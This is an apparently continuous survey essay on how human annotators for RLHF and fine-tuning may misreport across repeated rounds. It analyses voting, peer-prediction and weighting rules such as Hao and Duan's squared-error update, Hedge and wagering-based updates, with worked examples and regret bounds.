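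Voting question by question is truthful when the provider knows the full set of questions beforehand. That guarantee fails here because the votes in one round determine the questions in the next.

Questions can also reveal what other people have said. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Vote Elicitation*, describe an election in which two voters approve or reject three candidates and the organiser tries to ask as few questions as possible. The second voter values candidate a at 1, b at 3/4 and c at 0. If both voters fill in a whole ballot at once, the second does best by approving a and b. But if the organiser asks one question at a time, the first question to the second voter depends on the first voter's answers. If that question is about a, the second voter can infer that the first voter approved a and b. Approving only a then makes a the sure winner instead of leaving a tie between a and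 b, which raises the second voter's expected value from 7/8 to 1. Annotators who read a model's latest answers get a similar hint, because the answers show which reports the provider has rewarded so far.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that questions create no new reasons to lie if each person's next question depends only on their own earlier answers and they learn nothing about the others. Meeting this condition may require the organiser to ask more questions. A provider would also have to stop using the updated model to write the pairs, since everybody's reports have shaped it.

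Lies of this kind may be rare in practice. *Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) simulated elections using four sets of real preferences. The organiser asked one voter at a time to compare two candidates, and announced after each answer who could still win. Voters could seldom gain by lying, and their lies had little effect on the final result. Avoiding risky questions reduced manipulation further, but the organiser then needed more questions to find the winner. However, these voters had a fixed list of candidates and could not contradict their own earlier answers. Annotators see new responses every round, so a provider would find contradictions much harder to notice.

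### Later weight

A provider that gives more weight to accurate annotators has to decide what counts as accurate. In an example from their 2026 paper, Hao and Duan suppose that annotators report the probability that one answer is better than another, and the provider later learns which answer proved better. A report within 0.2 of the outcome (1 or 0) earns a weight of 1 in the next round. A report that is off by more than 0.2 but no more than 0.5 earns 0.5, and anything further off earns nothing. An annotator who believes the probability is 0.6 can expect the following:

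| Report | Weight if the answer proves better | Weight if it proves worse | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.8, including the honest 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The annotator can double their expected weight by reporting 0.8 or more. Even pretending to favour the other answer earns more than honesty does.

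A rule for combining reports that makes honesty the best choice in a single round can still reward lying over repeated rounds. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla believe the probability is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, respectively, and the provider takes the median in round 1 and a weighted median after that. Anna can report 0.8 instead of 0.6 without changing the round 1 median of 0.5, and doing so doubles her expected weight in round 2. The median ensures that she can't improve the current result by lying, but it doesn't remove her incentive to lie for more weight in later rounds.

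More sophisticated weighting methods can also reward false reports. Crowdsourcing platforms often use expectation-maximisation, which estimates the right answers and the annotators' reliability together. The estimated answers tend to follow the majority, so annotators can increase their weight by reporting what they expect most others to report. Hedge, a standard method in online learning, shrinks weights exponentially with each squared error, so annotators with strong beliefs gain by exaggerating them. Hao and Duan prove that neither method is truthful, unlike their own squared-error rule.

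### What the other annotators do

Over many rounds, annotators can reward and punish one another for what they did in earlier rounds, which they can't do in a single round.

Suppose annotators 1, 2 and 3 vote in every round. In odd rounds, one option is worth 1.5 to annotator 1 and nothing to the others, while the alternative is worth 1 each to annotators 2 and 3. In even rounds, annotators 1 and 2 swap roles. If everyone votes honestly, annotators 1 and 2 each gain 1 every two rounds and annotator 3 gains 2. If annotators 1 and 2 agree to vote for each other's favourite, they each gain 1.5 and annotator 3 gains nothing. In a single round, neither would have any reason to keep the agreement. When the rounds continue, whoever breaks it gains 1 once but loses 0.5 in every later pair of rounds, so both will keep it if they expect enough further rounds.

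Majority votes, medians and VCG charges no longer make truthful reporting a dominant strategy when annotators can see and respond to one another's past reports, even if the provider carries nothing over from round to round. Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium as long as each annotator expects the others to stay honest whatever happens.

Peer prediction makes honest reporting an equilibrium, but not the only one, and repeated rounds give people time to find another. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with nearly 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk. In one version of the game, three players each received a random sweet in each of 20 rounds and told a clown which of two types it was. The clown paid each player by comparing their claim with another player's. Players could not talk, but they saw a summary of one another's earlier claims. They would each earn an average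 of $0.91 per round if everyone was honest, but $1.50 if everyone always claimed to have M&M's.

The share of games in which all three players followed the M&M's strategy rose from 8% to about 46% over 20 rounds, and only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. When both kinds of sweet paid equally well, more players began honestly, but 36% of games still ended with everyone claiming the more common sweet. In another version, with four players and 30 rounds, identical claims earned only $0.15, while honesty earned $0.50 on average. This stopped nearly all groups from settling on identical claims, but no group became honest.

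Most players who received a flat $0.90 per round and played alone were honest throughout. This doesn't show that flat pay is a good choice for fine-tuning, because the players could see their sweet at a glance, whereas an annotator has to read two long answers before they can report honestly. The experiment is stronger evidence that people can find a profitable pattern of reporting within 20 rounds without talking to each other.

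Later payment rules compare reports across several questions, and in simulations they are better at keeping people honest. *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) modelled a population whose members gradually switch to whatever pays more. When the payment rewarded only agreement, the population could end up giving identical reports even if at least half of its members began honestly. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which deducts money for agreement between answers to different questions, every starting mixture moved towards honesty when there were two possible answers. However, the simulated people could only be honest or always give the same answer, and real annotators can come up with other strategies.

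In one such strategy, annotators use the order of the questions to coordinate their answers. Suppose the provider pays two annotators 1 each whenever they agree on the current question, and deducts 1 from an annotator whose answer matches the other's previous answer. If both pick left in odd rounds and right in even rounds, they always agree and never match the previous answer. Each earns the maximum of 1 per round without reading anything.

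The one-shot proof does not cover this because it assumes that each annotator uses the same strategy for every question. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* instead considers annotators with no regret, meaning that in the long run no fixed strategy would have earned them more per round. It proves that no payment rule based on a fixed number of recent reports makes all such annotators honest, because they can agree on a sequence of answers as soon as the provider announces the rule. It also proves a positive result for annotators who choose between strategies according to what each strategy would have earned so far, and who settle quickly enough on the best one. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule, two such annotators end up either both honest or both reporting the opposite of what they think.

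A provider can disrupt the alternating pattern by showing each annotator the questions in a different random order. This doesn't help if annotators coordinate on a feature of the answers, such as length. There is also little evidence about how real people respond to these more elaborate payments. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for encouraging honest reports and found only limited and generally weak evidence that they work, partly because many are too complicated to explain to participants.

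### Keeping the rounds separate

A provider could avoid all these problems by hiring new annotators every round and carrying no data, prices, weights or trained model over to the next. Each round would then be a one-shot collection, so VCG charges and medians would again be truthful under their usual assumptions, and peer prediction would be truthful in equilibrium. Amin and colleagues make the same point about sales, where nobody has a reason to lie if a new buyer arrives each time and prices depend only on earlier buyers. Annotators could still collude within a round.

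Bringing in new annotators each round does not by itself remove the incentive to lie. In the vote on the chatbot's tone, annotator 1 lies only in round 1, and could leave afterwards and still benefit if someone with the same tastes took over. Anyone who cares about the final model has this incentive as long as one round's reports affect the next round's pairs. It may also be impossible to find new participants. Hospitals that share a model are the same participants every month, and a company that wants its products recommended can send a different person every week.

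Complete separation also loses most of the benefits of working in rounds. If every round restarts from the original model, annotators never judge the improved model's answers, which are the most useful to judge. New annotators also need time to learn the task, so six weekly batches from six new groups might all be as poor as a first batch.

If weights don't carry over from one round to the next, the provider also can't learn whom to trust. Suppose one annotator is always right and another always reports 0.5. Their average is always off by 0.25, a squared error of 0.0625. The provider's regret relative to relying on the better annotator is therefore 6.25 after 100 rounds and 62.5 after 1,000, in line with Hao and Duan's result on plain averaging.

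Partial separation is cheaper and lets annotators stay for the whole contract. A provider can fix its prices for that period, hide each annotator's reports from the others, and change who is compared with whom. These steps reduce the ratchet effect and collusion. But the provider still needs the latest model to write the pairs and past accuracy to set the weights, so those two incentives to lie remain.

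## Weighting annotators by their track record

If a provider gives accurate annotators more weight, annotators who want influence will report whatever makes them look accurate. Hao and Duan designed a rule for updating weights under which honest reports make annotators look most accurate. The rule rewards accuracy with more weight in later rounds, so it involves no payments. They introduced it in a short conference paper and extended it in May 2026, adding a version for providers that can ask only one annotator per round.

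### How a round works

Every annotator starts with a weight of 1. Each round then has three stages:

1. **Reporting.** The provider shows all annotators the same $m$ pairs of answers. For each pair, they report how likely they think it is that the first answer is the better one.
2. **Training.** The provider averages the reports on each pair in proportion to the annotators' weights, then updates the model with DPO.
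3. **Reweighting.** The provider finds out which answers were right and reduces each annotator's weight according to their errors.

Suppose annotator $i$ reported $q_{ij}$ for pair $j$, and the outcome $x_j$ is 1 if the first answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The new weight is

$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(q_{ij} - x_j)^2\right)$$

where the step size $\alpha$ sets how strongly the provider reacts to errors. For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.25 and let there be one pair, for which Anna reports 0.6 and Ben 0.2. If the first answer turns out to be right, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.64, so their weights fall to 0.96 and 0.84. Anna's report then counts for 53% of the average in the next round.

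Annotators' weights never rise, but training uses just their relative sizes. With 50 annotators and 20 pairs, updating the weights takes only about 4,000 arithmetic operations per round and no extra training runs.

### Why honesty earns the most weight

The update works like the quadratic scoring rule, with weight in place of money. An annotator who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $q$ can expect the provider to multiply their weight by

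$$1 - \alpha\big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big]$$

This is highest when $q = p$. It doesn't depend on the other annotators' reports, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Over several rounds, an annotator's weight is a product of such factors. If outcomes in different rounds are independent, and reports don't affect which questions come later, honesty maximises the expected weight in every later round. It therefore maximises the total over all rounds, which is what Hao and Duan assume annotators want.

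Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, had already shown that this update is truthful for annotators who care about their weight in the next round. Their motivating example was websites that combine election polls and rate the pollsters. They proved that, among updates that multiply a weight by a factor depending on the annotator's own report and the outcome, only those based on proper scoring rules make honesty the best strategy. They also proved that no group can raise its total expected weight by lying together. These results apply to an annotator's weight, not to their share of the total weight.

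Hedge, which rewards exaggeration, multiplies the weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{squared error}}$ instead, where $\eta$ is its learning rate. An annotator who believes the probability is 0.8 can expect the following, with $\eta = 1$ for Hedge and $\alpha = 0.25$ for Hao and Duan's update:

| Report | Hedge factor if the answer is right | Hedge factor if it is wrong | Expected factor, Hedge | Expected factor, Hao and Duan |
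|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.961 | 0.527 | 0.874 | 0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.445 | 0.881 | 0.958 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.874 | 0.950 |

The best report under Hedge is about 0.90. An exponential curve flattens as errors grow, so a large error lowers an annotator's weight relatively little. The annotator therefore gains by risking a large error to get a better result if the favoured answer is right.

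Under Hedge, annotators who care about the logarithm of their weight would do best to report truthfully, because that logarithm falls in proportion to their squared error. Which update elicits truthful reports therefore depends on how annotators feel about risk. Hao and Duan's update suits annotators who want the highest expected weight, and they acknowledge that their proof would be hard to extend to those who prefer a smaller but safer weight.

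A lower learning rate also reduces the exaggeration. At a rate of 0.05, the annotator who believes 0.8 does best to report about 0.805. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, note that earlier work proved Hedge approximately truthful, and that approximate truthfulness can be enough for low regret under some assumptions. So annotators who want more weight should do little harm to a provider that uses Hedge with a low learning rate.

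### How much the provider can lose

Hao and Duan prove their regret bound by following the total weight of all $N$ annotators over $T$ rounds:

1. The final total is at least the weight of the most accurate annotator. If that person makes few errors, the total can't have fallen far.
2. In each round, the total falls by a fraction equal to $\alpha$ times the annotators' average squared error, counting each annotator in proportion to their weight. If the people with most of the weight make large errors, the total falls quickly.
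3. Both can hold only if the weighted average error stays close to the best annotator's error. Over all rounds, the difference is at most $\frac{\ln N}{\alpha} + \frac{9\alpha T}{8}$.
4. The squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors, so the provider's combined report does at least this well.

A small $\alpha$ makes the first term in step 3 large because the provider is slow to drop poor annotators. A large $\alpha$ makes the second term large because the provider overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise, and the bound it gives, are

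$$\alpha = \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}}, \qquad R(T) \le 3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

With five annotators, this comes to:

| Rounds | Step size $\alpha$ | Bound on regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 116 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.053 | 0.12 |

A provider that ignored its annotators and always used 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25 on every question, so its regret could never exceed 0.25 per round. Hao and Duan's guarantee is no better than that until the 116th round, which takes more than two years of weekly updates. Over a six-week contract, their bound is too loose to rule anything out, because squared error can't exceed 1 anyway. With 50 annotators, the proof doesn't apply to fewer than 14 rounds, because it needs $\alpha$ to be below 0.5.

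The provider would probably do much better than this bound in practice. The bound has to hold even if annotators' accuracy changes completely from week to week, so it is the same for 20 questions a week as for 20,000. If accuracy is fairly stable, the provider would be able to tell who is reliable after one week of 20,000 questions.

Hedge is a faster method for squared errors. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) point out in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that if annotators are honest, a well-tuned Hedge has a total regret of order $\ln N$, however many rounds there are. At a learning rate of 0.5, the bound is $2\ln N$, which for five annotators is about 3.2 in total, or 0.16 per round over 20 rounds. But at that rate, the annotator who believes 0.8 would report about 0.85, so the provider must accept some exaggeration to learn quickly.

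Low regret only means doing nearly as well as the best single annotator, and a group can often do better than that. Suppose Anna is always right about cooking and reports 0.5 on every coding question, while Ben does the opposite. If half the questions are about each subject, both have a mean squared error of 0.125. Their plain average is always off by 0.25, so its squared error is only 0.0625. If Anna became slightly more accurate than Ben, the update would gradually give her nearly all the weight, and the error would rise towards hers. The provider could keep separate weights for each subject, but it would need a long record in each one. Hao and Duan leave annotators who can judge only some of the questions to future work.

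### Averages, majorities and medians

Hao and Duan compare their update with several existing methods. Under plain averaging, weights never change, so annotators who care only about their weight have no reason to lie. Annotators who want to steer the model have a reason to lie under ordinary RLHF. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, such an annotator can always gain by exaggerating a little more.

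Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses only the annotators' reports. Suppose its starting estimate is that each of three annotators is right 70% of the time, and two of them choose the first answer. EM then gives the third a 93% probability of being right for choosing the first answer too, and 30% for choosing the second. The third annotator gains weight by agreeing, even when certain that the others are wrong. In Hao and Duan's worst case, one annotator is always right, all the others are always wrong, and EM chooses the majority's answer in every round. The comparison is a little unfair to EM, which people use because they have no outcomes to check.

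The first of Hao and Duan's two papers calls the median untruthful. The second proves only that the median's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if everyone is honest, although its conclusion still lists the median among the untruthful methods. The difference comes from what the papers assume annotators want. The first paper gives a weight of 1 to the annotator whose report is the median and 0 to the others. If two people report 0.3 and 0.7, a third who believes 0.9 can earn that weight only by reporting a number between those two. The first paper also shows that everyone reporting the same number is an equilibrium, whatever they believe.

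The median is truthful in the single-peaked setting that Moulin studied, but its regret is high because it gives a consistently accurate annotator no more weight than anyone else. If most annotators are always wrong, the median is always wrong too, even when one annotator is always right.

### Asking one annotator per round

Collecting every annotator's opinion on every pair is expensive, so in Hao and Duan's second version, the provider picks one annotator per round, with probability proportional to their weight, and uses only that person's reports.

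The standard method for this situation is EXP3, a variant of Hedge. It divides the selected annotator's squared error by their chance of selection, to make up for the rounds when that annotator isn't selected. This also gives annotators more reason to exaggerate. With five annotators, each has a 20% chance of selection in the first round, so EXP3 multiplies the selected annotator's squared error by five. At a rate of 0.2, an annotator therefore gains as much by exaggerating in that round as they would under Hedge at a rate of 1.

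Hao and Duan again replace the exponential with a linear update. Each annotator's weight consists of a fixed minimum $\beta$, which keeps everyone in the running, and an earned part $\gamma_i$, which starts at 1:

$$w_i = (1-\beta)\,\gamma_i + \beta$$

If the provider selects annotator $i$, who had a probability $\theta_i$ of selection and whose mean squared error is $\ell_i$, it multiplies $\gamma_i$ by

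$$1 - \frac{\alpha\,\ell_i}{\theta_i}\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\theta_i}\right)$$

The factor is linear in the squared error, so an annotator maximises their expected weight in the next round by reporting honestly, as long as $\alpha$ is smaller than $\theta_i$.

Hao and Duan's regret bound for this version, $2\sqrt{7NT\ln N}$, doesn't hold. One step of the proof works only if $\beta$ is at least 0.5, but their formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.04 for five annotators and 2,500 rounds, and a smaller one for more rounds.

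The problem affects the provider's choices as well as the proof. Each annotator's earned part can only shrink, while the minimum stays fixed. Suppose the best annotator is 80% sure of each answer and is right 80% of the time, which gives a mean squared error of 0.16. After 100,000 rounds with five annotators, this person's earned part would be about 0.00002, compared with a minimum of 0.007. The earned parts of less accurate annotators would be even smaller, so the provider would again be choosing almost at random. As the number of rounds grows, the provider chooses this way in nearly all of them, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

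A provider could avoid this by choosing an annotator at random in a fixed share of rounds and by earned weight in the rest. Mortazavi and colleagues studied an earlier truthful rule of this kind, for annotators who want to maximize their chance of being chosen in the next round. They proved that its regret can grow as fast as $T^{2/3}$, and left open whether another truthful rule could achieve $\sqrt{T}$.

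### Newcomers and mistaken outcomes

Since weights only fall, a provider that asks everyone in each round must set newcomers' weights carefully. After 500 rounds with $\alpha = 0.053$, the annotator with a mean squared error of 0.16 would have a weight of about 0.014. A newcomer who started at 1 would count for more than 70 times as much. Annotators with poor records could also return under another name to get a newcomer's weight.

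If newcomers start with a low weight, good ones may take a long time to make up for it. Hao and Duan show that a newcomer $i$ who is more accurate than an existing annotator $k$ will overtake them, in expected weight, within

$$\frac{\ln(w_k / w_i)}{\alpha\,\Delta}$$

rounds, rounded up, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between their expected squared errors in any round. They describe this as quick adaptation. But if the newcomer starts with a tenth of the other's weight and the difference in squared error is 0.1, the limit is 431 rounds at $\alpha = 0.053$. In a 20-round contract, where $\alpha$ is 0.27, such a newcomer would need more than 80 rounds and would never catch up.

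The provider may also record some outcomes incorrectly. If it does so with probability $\varepsilon$, annotators earn the most weight by predicting the record instead of the truth. With 10% errors, someone who believes 0.8 does best to report 0.74. Hao and Duan prove that nobody gains by moving a report more than $\varepsilon$ away from their belief, and that the errors add at most $2\varepsilon$ to the regret per round. With 10% errors, this bound is 0.2, nearly as much as the provider could lose by always using 0.5.

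This result covers only errors that are random and unrelated to the reports. If the person who checks the answers prefers long ones, annotators can earn weight by predicting that preference, and the provider will train the model on it.

### Tests with simulated annotators and radio data

Hao and Duan first simulated five annotators who judged 20 pairs per round. The best annotator's reports were within 0.1 of the right answer, and the others were off by about 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. After 500 rounds, the best annotator had more than 90% of the total weight. In the version with one annotator per round, the chance of selecting the best annotator was close to 80% after 2,500 rounds. The flaw in that version hardly shows here because the best annotator makes almost no errors.

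The test is easy because three of the five annotators always lean towards the wrong answer, but learning whom to trust still takes time. If errors are spread evenly within each annotator's range, the formula gives the best annotator about 48% of the weight after six rounds and 68% after 20, with $\alpha$ set for contracts of those lengths. In further simulations with up to 25 annotators, learning took longer in larger groups.

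With 50 annotators, regret per round approached zero under Hao and Duan's update as the number of rounds grew, but it didn't fall under EM, Hedge or the median. The result for Hedge is surprising because Hedge used the same rate as Hao and Duan's update, about 0.08 for 500 rounds, and at that rate the two updates are almost identical. An annotator who wants weight would shift a report by less than 0.01 under Hedge, and Hedge's regret per round shrinks towards zero when everyone is honest. The difference therefore probably comes from how the simulated annotators lied, not from any incentive Hedge gave them.

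The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify a radio channel as busy or idle, using a dataset of about 500,000 WiFi transmissions over four channels. The reports were probabilities based on radio measurements, and the researchers varied their noise and bias to simulate annotators of different quality. Each of the 20 rounds had 20,000 examples for training and 5,000 for testing.

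Hao and Duan's update beat the median, Hedge, EM and two more recent methods for every size of GPT-2 they tried. It also beat the median with 5, 15 and 25 annotators, though its lead narrowed somewhat as the group grew. Both findings also held when the provider asked only one annotator per round.

The measure of success was the share of test questions that the fine-tuned model got right and the original model got wrong. This ignores questions that the original got right and the fine-tuned model got wrong. A model that corrected 30% of the answers and got another 30% newly wrong would score 30% but be no more accurate than before. The measure therefore can't support Hao and Duan's statement that the data from EM and Hedge left the model worse than the original GPT-2.

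The experiment suggests that the update can be useful within 20 rounds, where the regret bound guarantees very little. It used radio measurements, so it doesn't show how people who want more weight would respond.

### Questions with an answer that arrives later

This mechanism depends on the provider eventually learning which answer was right. The first paper was about fine-tuning in general, but the 2026 paper concentrates on factual questions from mobile services. For example, a navigation company might ask drivers whether a road was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 pm. California has nearly 40,000 detectors in its road surfaces, and outside companies receive their data after a delay, so the company can check the drivers' reports later. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check.

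If the provider learns all the outcomes at the end of each round, it could train the model on them instead of on the reports. The drivers' reports are useful only if the model must be updated before the detector data arrive. By the next weekly update, the company would already have better data than those reports.

The update makes more sense when checking is expensive. A provider could collect thousands of reports, have experts check a small random sample after the annotators have finished, and calculate the weights from that sample. Annotators would still do best by reporting honestly, because the expected average error on a random sample equals the average error on all the questions. The provider could then train on reports for many questions that nobody had checked. Annotators must not be able to tell which questions the experts will check, as with golden questions, and the experts must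 be able to tell which answer is right.

### The best annotator when tastes differ

Developers now use human judgements mainly for qualities that no program can check, and these often include matters of taste. If 60% of users prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one, neither group is mistaken. The provider still has to choose an outcome to score annotators' judgements against, and that choice determines who counts as accurate.

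Suppose the provider scores annotators against the choice of a randomly selected user. Three of its five annotators like brief answers and always report 1 for them, while the other two like detailed answers and always report 0. The mean squared error is 0.4 for each of the first three and 0.6 for each of the other two. After 20 rounds with $\alpha = 0.27$, the share of the total weight held by the two who prefer detail falls from 40% to about 16%. The annotators represented the provider's users well at the start, but the minority has now lost most of its influence.

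The annotators can avoid this by reporting 0.6, their estimate of the share of users who prefer brief answers. This report is honest if the question is what a random user will choose, and its mean squared error is 0.24. All five annotators would then keep equal weights, but they would be forecasting other people's preferences, which the provider could find out by asking a sample of users.

Whether this matters depends on why the provider asks annotators at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles they can have:

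- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The best annotator is the one who agrees with them most often. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, using 75% agreement with their own judgements as a rough threshold when they selected annotators.
- **Evidence.** Annotators help the provider find something out. On a question of fact, the best annotator is the one who is right most often, as in the traffic example. If the provider wants to know what a population prefers, it needs a representative group of annotators or people who are good at judging what others want.
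- **Authority.** Annotators have a right to help decide how the model behaves because they represent the public. Their say comes from who they are, so reducing someone's weight for disagreeing with an expert would defeat the purpose.

Coyne advises against checking annotators against the designers' own answers when the aim is to learn a population's preferences or to give its representatives a say. Hao and Duan's update needs a reference answer for every judgement it scores. It suits questions of fact and annotators who are meant to apply the designers' own judgement. It can also reward annotators who accurately predict what most people want, but it gives the provider no reason to keep listening to a minority.

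Methods that estimate reliability from the reports alone have a similar problem. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe a common method that gives each annotator a reliability parameter in the preference model. This parameter measures how closely the annotator's choices follow a reward that is assumed to be the same for everyone, so someone who carefully and consistently wants something else can look just like someone who guesses.

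Choosing which annotators to trust can change the training data considerably. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, so averaging many reports may not cancel it out.

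## When annotators plan several rounds ahead

Under Hao and Duan's squared-error update, annotators who want to maximize their expected weight do best by being honest in every round, if outcomes in different rounds are independent. But annotators may care more about how their weight compares with their colleagues', about being chosen in a particular week, or about how the finished model behaves. Computer scientists have studied the first two motives since 2017 as the problem of learning from self-interested experts. Even small changes in what the experts want can make lying worthwhile.

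### The provider's measure of error

In Roughgarden and Schrijvers' model, experts try to maximize their expected weight in the next round. If the provider measures its loss by squared error, the standard weight update, which Hao and Duan also use, keeps these experts honest and has low regret.

A provider may care about plain distance from the right answer, as the polling website FiveThirtyEight did when it rated pollsters. Weights that fall in proportion to this distance reward annotators for exaggerating, just as payments based on it do. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, removes that incentive, but the weights then no longer follow the error the provider cares about. For example, someone who always reports 0.5 has the same average distance from the truth as someone who always reports 0 or 1 and is right half the time. Their mean squared errors are 0.25 and 0.5, so the cautious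 annotator gets far more weight without being any more useful to the provider.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers use this mismatch to prove that no truthful update can make regret vanish, and they extend the result to untruthful updates that meet mild conditions. They also compare how well a provider can do with honest and self-interested experts when it has to pick one of two answers in each round. With honest experts, the provider can keep its total error to about twice that of the best expert, while the best truthful method Roughgarden and Schrijvers found for self-interested experts guarantees only 3.4 times. If the provider may pick at random, these multiples fall to about 1 and 2.6.

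### Weight and share of weight

Freeman and colleagues point out that doubling everyone's weight doesn't increase anyone's influence, because influence depends on an annotator's share of the total weight. The report that maximises an annotator's expected weight doesn't always maximise their expected share.

Suppose Anna and Ben have equal weights and $\alpha$ is 0.5, about what Hao and Duan's formula gives for five annotators and six rounds. Anna believes the probability is 0.6, and Ben reports 0.9. Ben's weight falls to 0.995 if the first answer is right and to 0.595 if it is wrong. If Anna reports $q$, her expected share in the next round is

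$$0.6\cdot\frac{1-0.5(1-q)^2}{1-0.5(1-q)^2+0.995}\;+\;0.4\cdot\frac{1-0.5q^2}{1-0.5q^2+0.595}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{0.6}{0.4}\cdot\frac{K_1}{K_0}, \qquad K=\frac{B}{(A+B)^2}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are Anna's and Ben's new weights. $K$ measures how much a little extra weight would add to Anna's share, with $K_1$ for the case where the first answer is right and $K_0$ for the case where it is wrong. If the two were equal, her best report would be 0.6. They are in fact 0.273 and 0.293, and the solution is about 0.583.

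Extra weight raises Anna's share more when her weight is lower, and her weight is lower when the answer she favours turns out wrong. So she hedges slightly towards 0.5. When $\alpha$ is small, neither outcome changes the weights much, so $K_1$ and $K_0$ are both close to a quarter and the distortion is only about $0.05\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, her best report is 0.595.

The distortion can be larger in a bigger group. Freeman and colleagues show that an annotator who believes 0.5 can gain by reporting more than 0.5 when there are at least two others and they all report 0. If the first answer is right, the others lose a lot of weight, so a good score adds most to the annotator's share in that case. With nine others and $\alpha = 0.5$, the best report is about 0.62, although it raises the annotator's expected share only from 12.6% to 12.7%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the best report is 0.52.

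### Betting with shares

Freeman and colleagues' remedy comes from wagering mechanisms, in which people bet on their own forecasts against one another. In their Weighted-Score Update, every annotator stakes a fraction $\eta$ of their share in each round. Those who do better than average win some share from those who do worse. If annotator $i$ has a share $\pi_i$ and a squared error $\ell_i$, the new share is

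$$\pi_i\Big(1-\eta\big(\ell_i-\textstyle\sum_j \pi_j\ell_j\big)\Big)$$

The shares always add up to 1, so the provider never has to divide by a total that depends on the outcome. Each new share is a linear function of the annotator's own squared error, so annotators do best by reporting honestly, as under the quadratic scoring rule. Mortazavi and colleagues note that the only truthful rules that update shares directly are bets of this kind, where nobody can lose more than they have and the total stays the same.

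The provider loses little or nothing by using this update. Its regret bound, $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, is slightly lower than Hao and Duan's. Freeman and colleagues tested the update on FiveThirtyEight readers' forecasts for a season of 267 American football games. Given the same reports, it had almost the same regret as the standard update, though Hedge did better than both.

### Honesty over the whole contract

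The Weighted-Score Update is truthful only for annotators who look one round ahead. Freeman and colleagues give an example with two annotators and two rounds. The first annotator's beliefs are 0.7 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, while the second annotator reports 0.4 and then 0. If the first annotator wants the largest share after both rounds and $\eta$ is 0.5, their best first report is about 0.694, slightly below their belief of 0.7.

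An annotator can win the most when the two annotators hold equal shares of the total weight, because both then have a lot to stake. The first annotator expects to do better than the second in round 2, so they want to enter it with a share close to a half. A slightly more cautious report in round 1 makes that more likely. The gain is only about four millionths of the total weight, but Freeman and colleagues leave open whether other cases offer more.

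In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) assume that annotators may care about any combination of later rounds, such as only the last one or all of them equally. The provider runs Hedge with learning rate $\eta$ and follows one annotator per round, chosen at random in proportion to their weight. Any report further than $4\eta$ from an annotator's belief is worse for that annotator than some other report, whatever the other annotators do. With five annotators and 500 rounds, their formula gives an $\eta$ of about 0.018, so a sensible annotator reports within about 0.07 of their true belief.

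This is stronger than ordinary approximate truthfulness, which limits only an annotator's gain from lying. A provider could limit that gain by following a random annotator most of the time, but the most profitable lie would be as large as before.

Freeman and colleagues had already designed a lottery under which exact honesty is best over all rounds, but they couldn't prove that its regret per round shrinks towards zero. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, proved this for a similar lottery of their own. In their version, the provider goes through all the earlier questions again before each round:

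1. For each question, it picks one annotator at random.
2. It gives that annotator a penalty point with a probability of $\tfrac12$ plus a quarter of their squared error on the question.
3. It follows the annotator with the fewest points, breaking ties at random.

Reporting honestly minimises an annotator's chance of getting a point on each question. At most one annotator can get a point per question, so the value of avoiding it doesn't depend on how the others did on that question. If there were a separate draw for each annotator, the value would depend on the others' results, and Komiyama and colleagues prove that this version isn't truthful even with two annotators and two rounds.

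| | What annotators want | Regret bound for squared error | When honesty is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughgarden and Schrijvers | Most weight in the next round | Order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ | One round ahead |
| Freeman and colleagues | Largest share in the next round | $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$ | One round ahead |
| Frongillo and colleagues | To be followed in any later rounds | $2\sqrt{10\,T\ln N}$ | Whole horizon, to within $4\eta$ |
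| Komiyama and colleagues | To be followed in any later rounds | Order $\sqrt{TN}\,\log T$ | Whole horizon, exactly |

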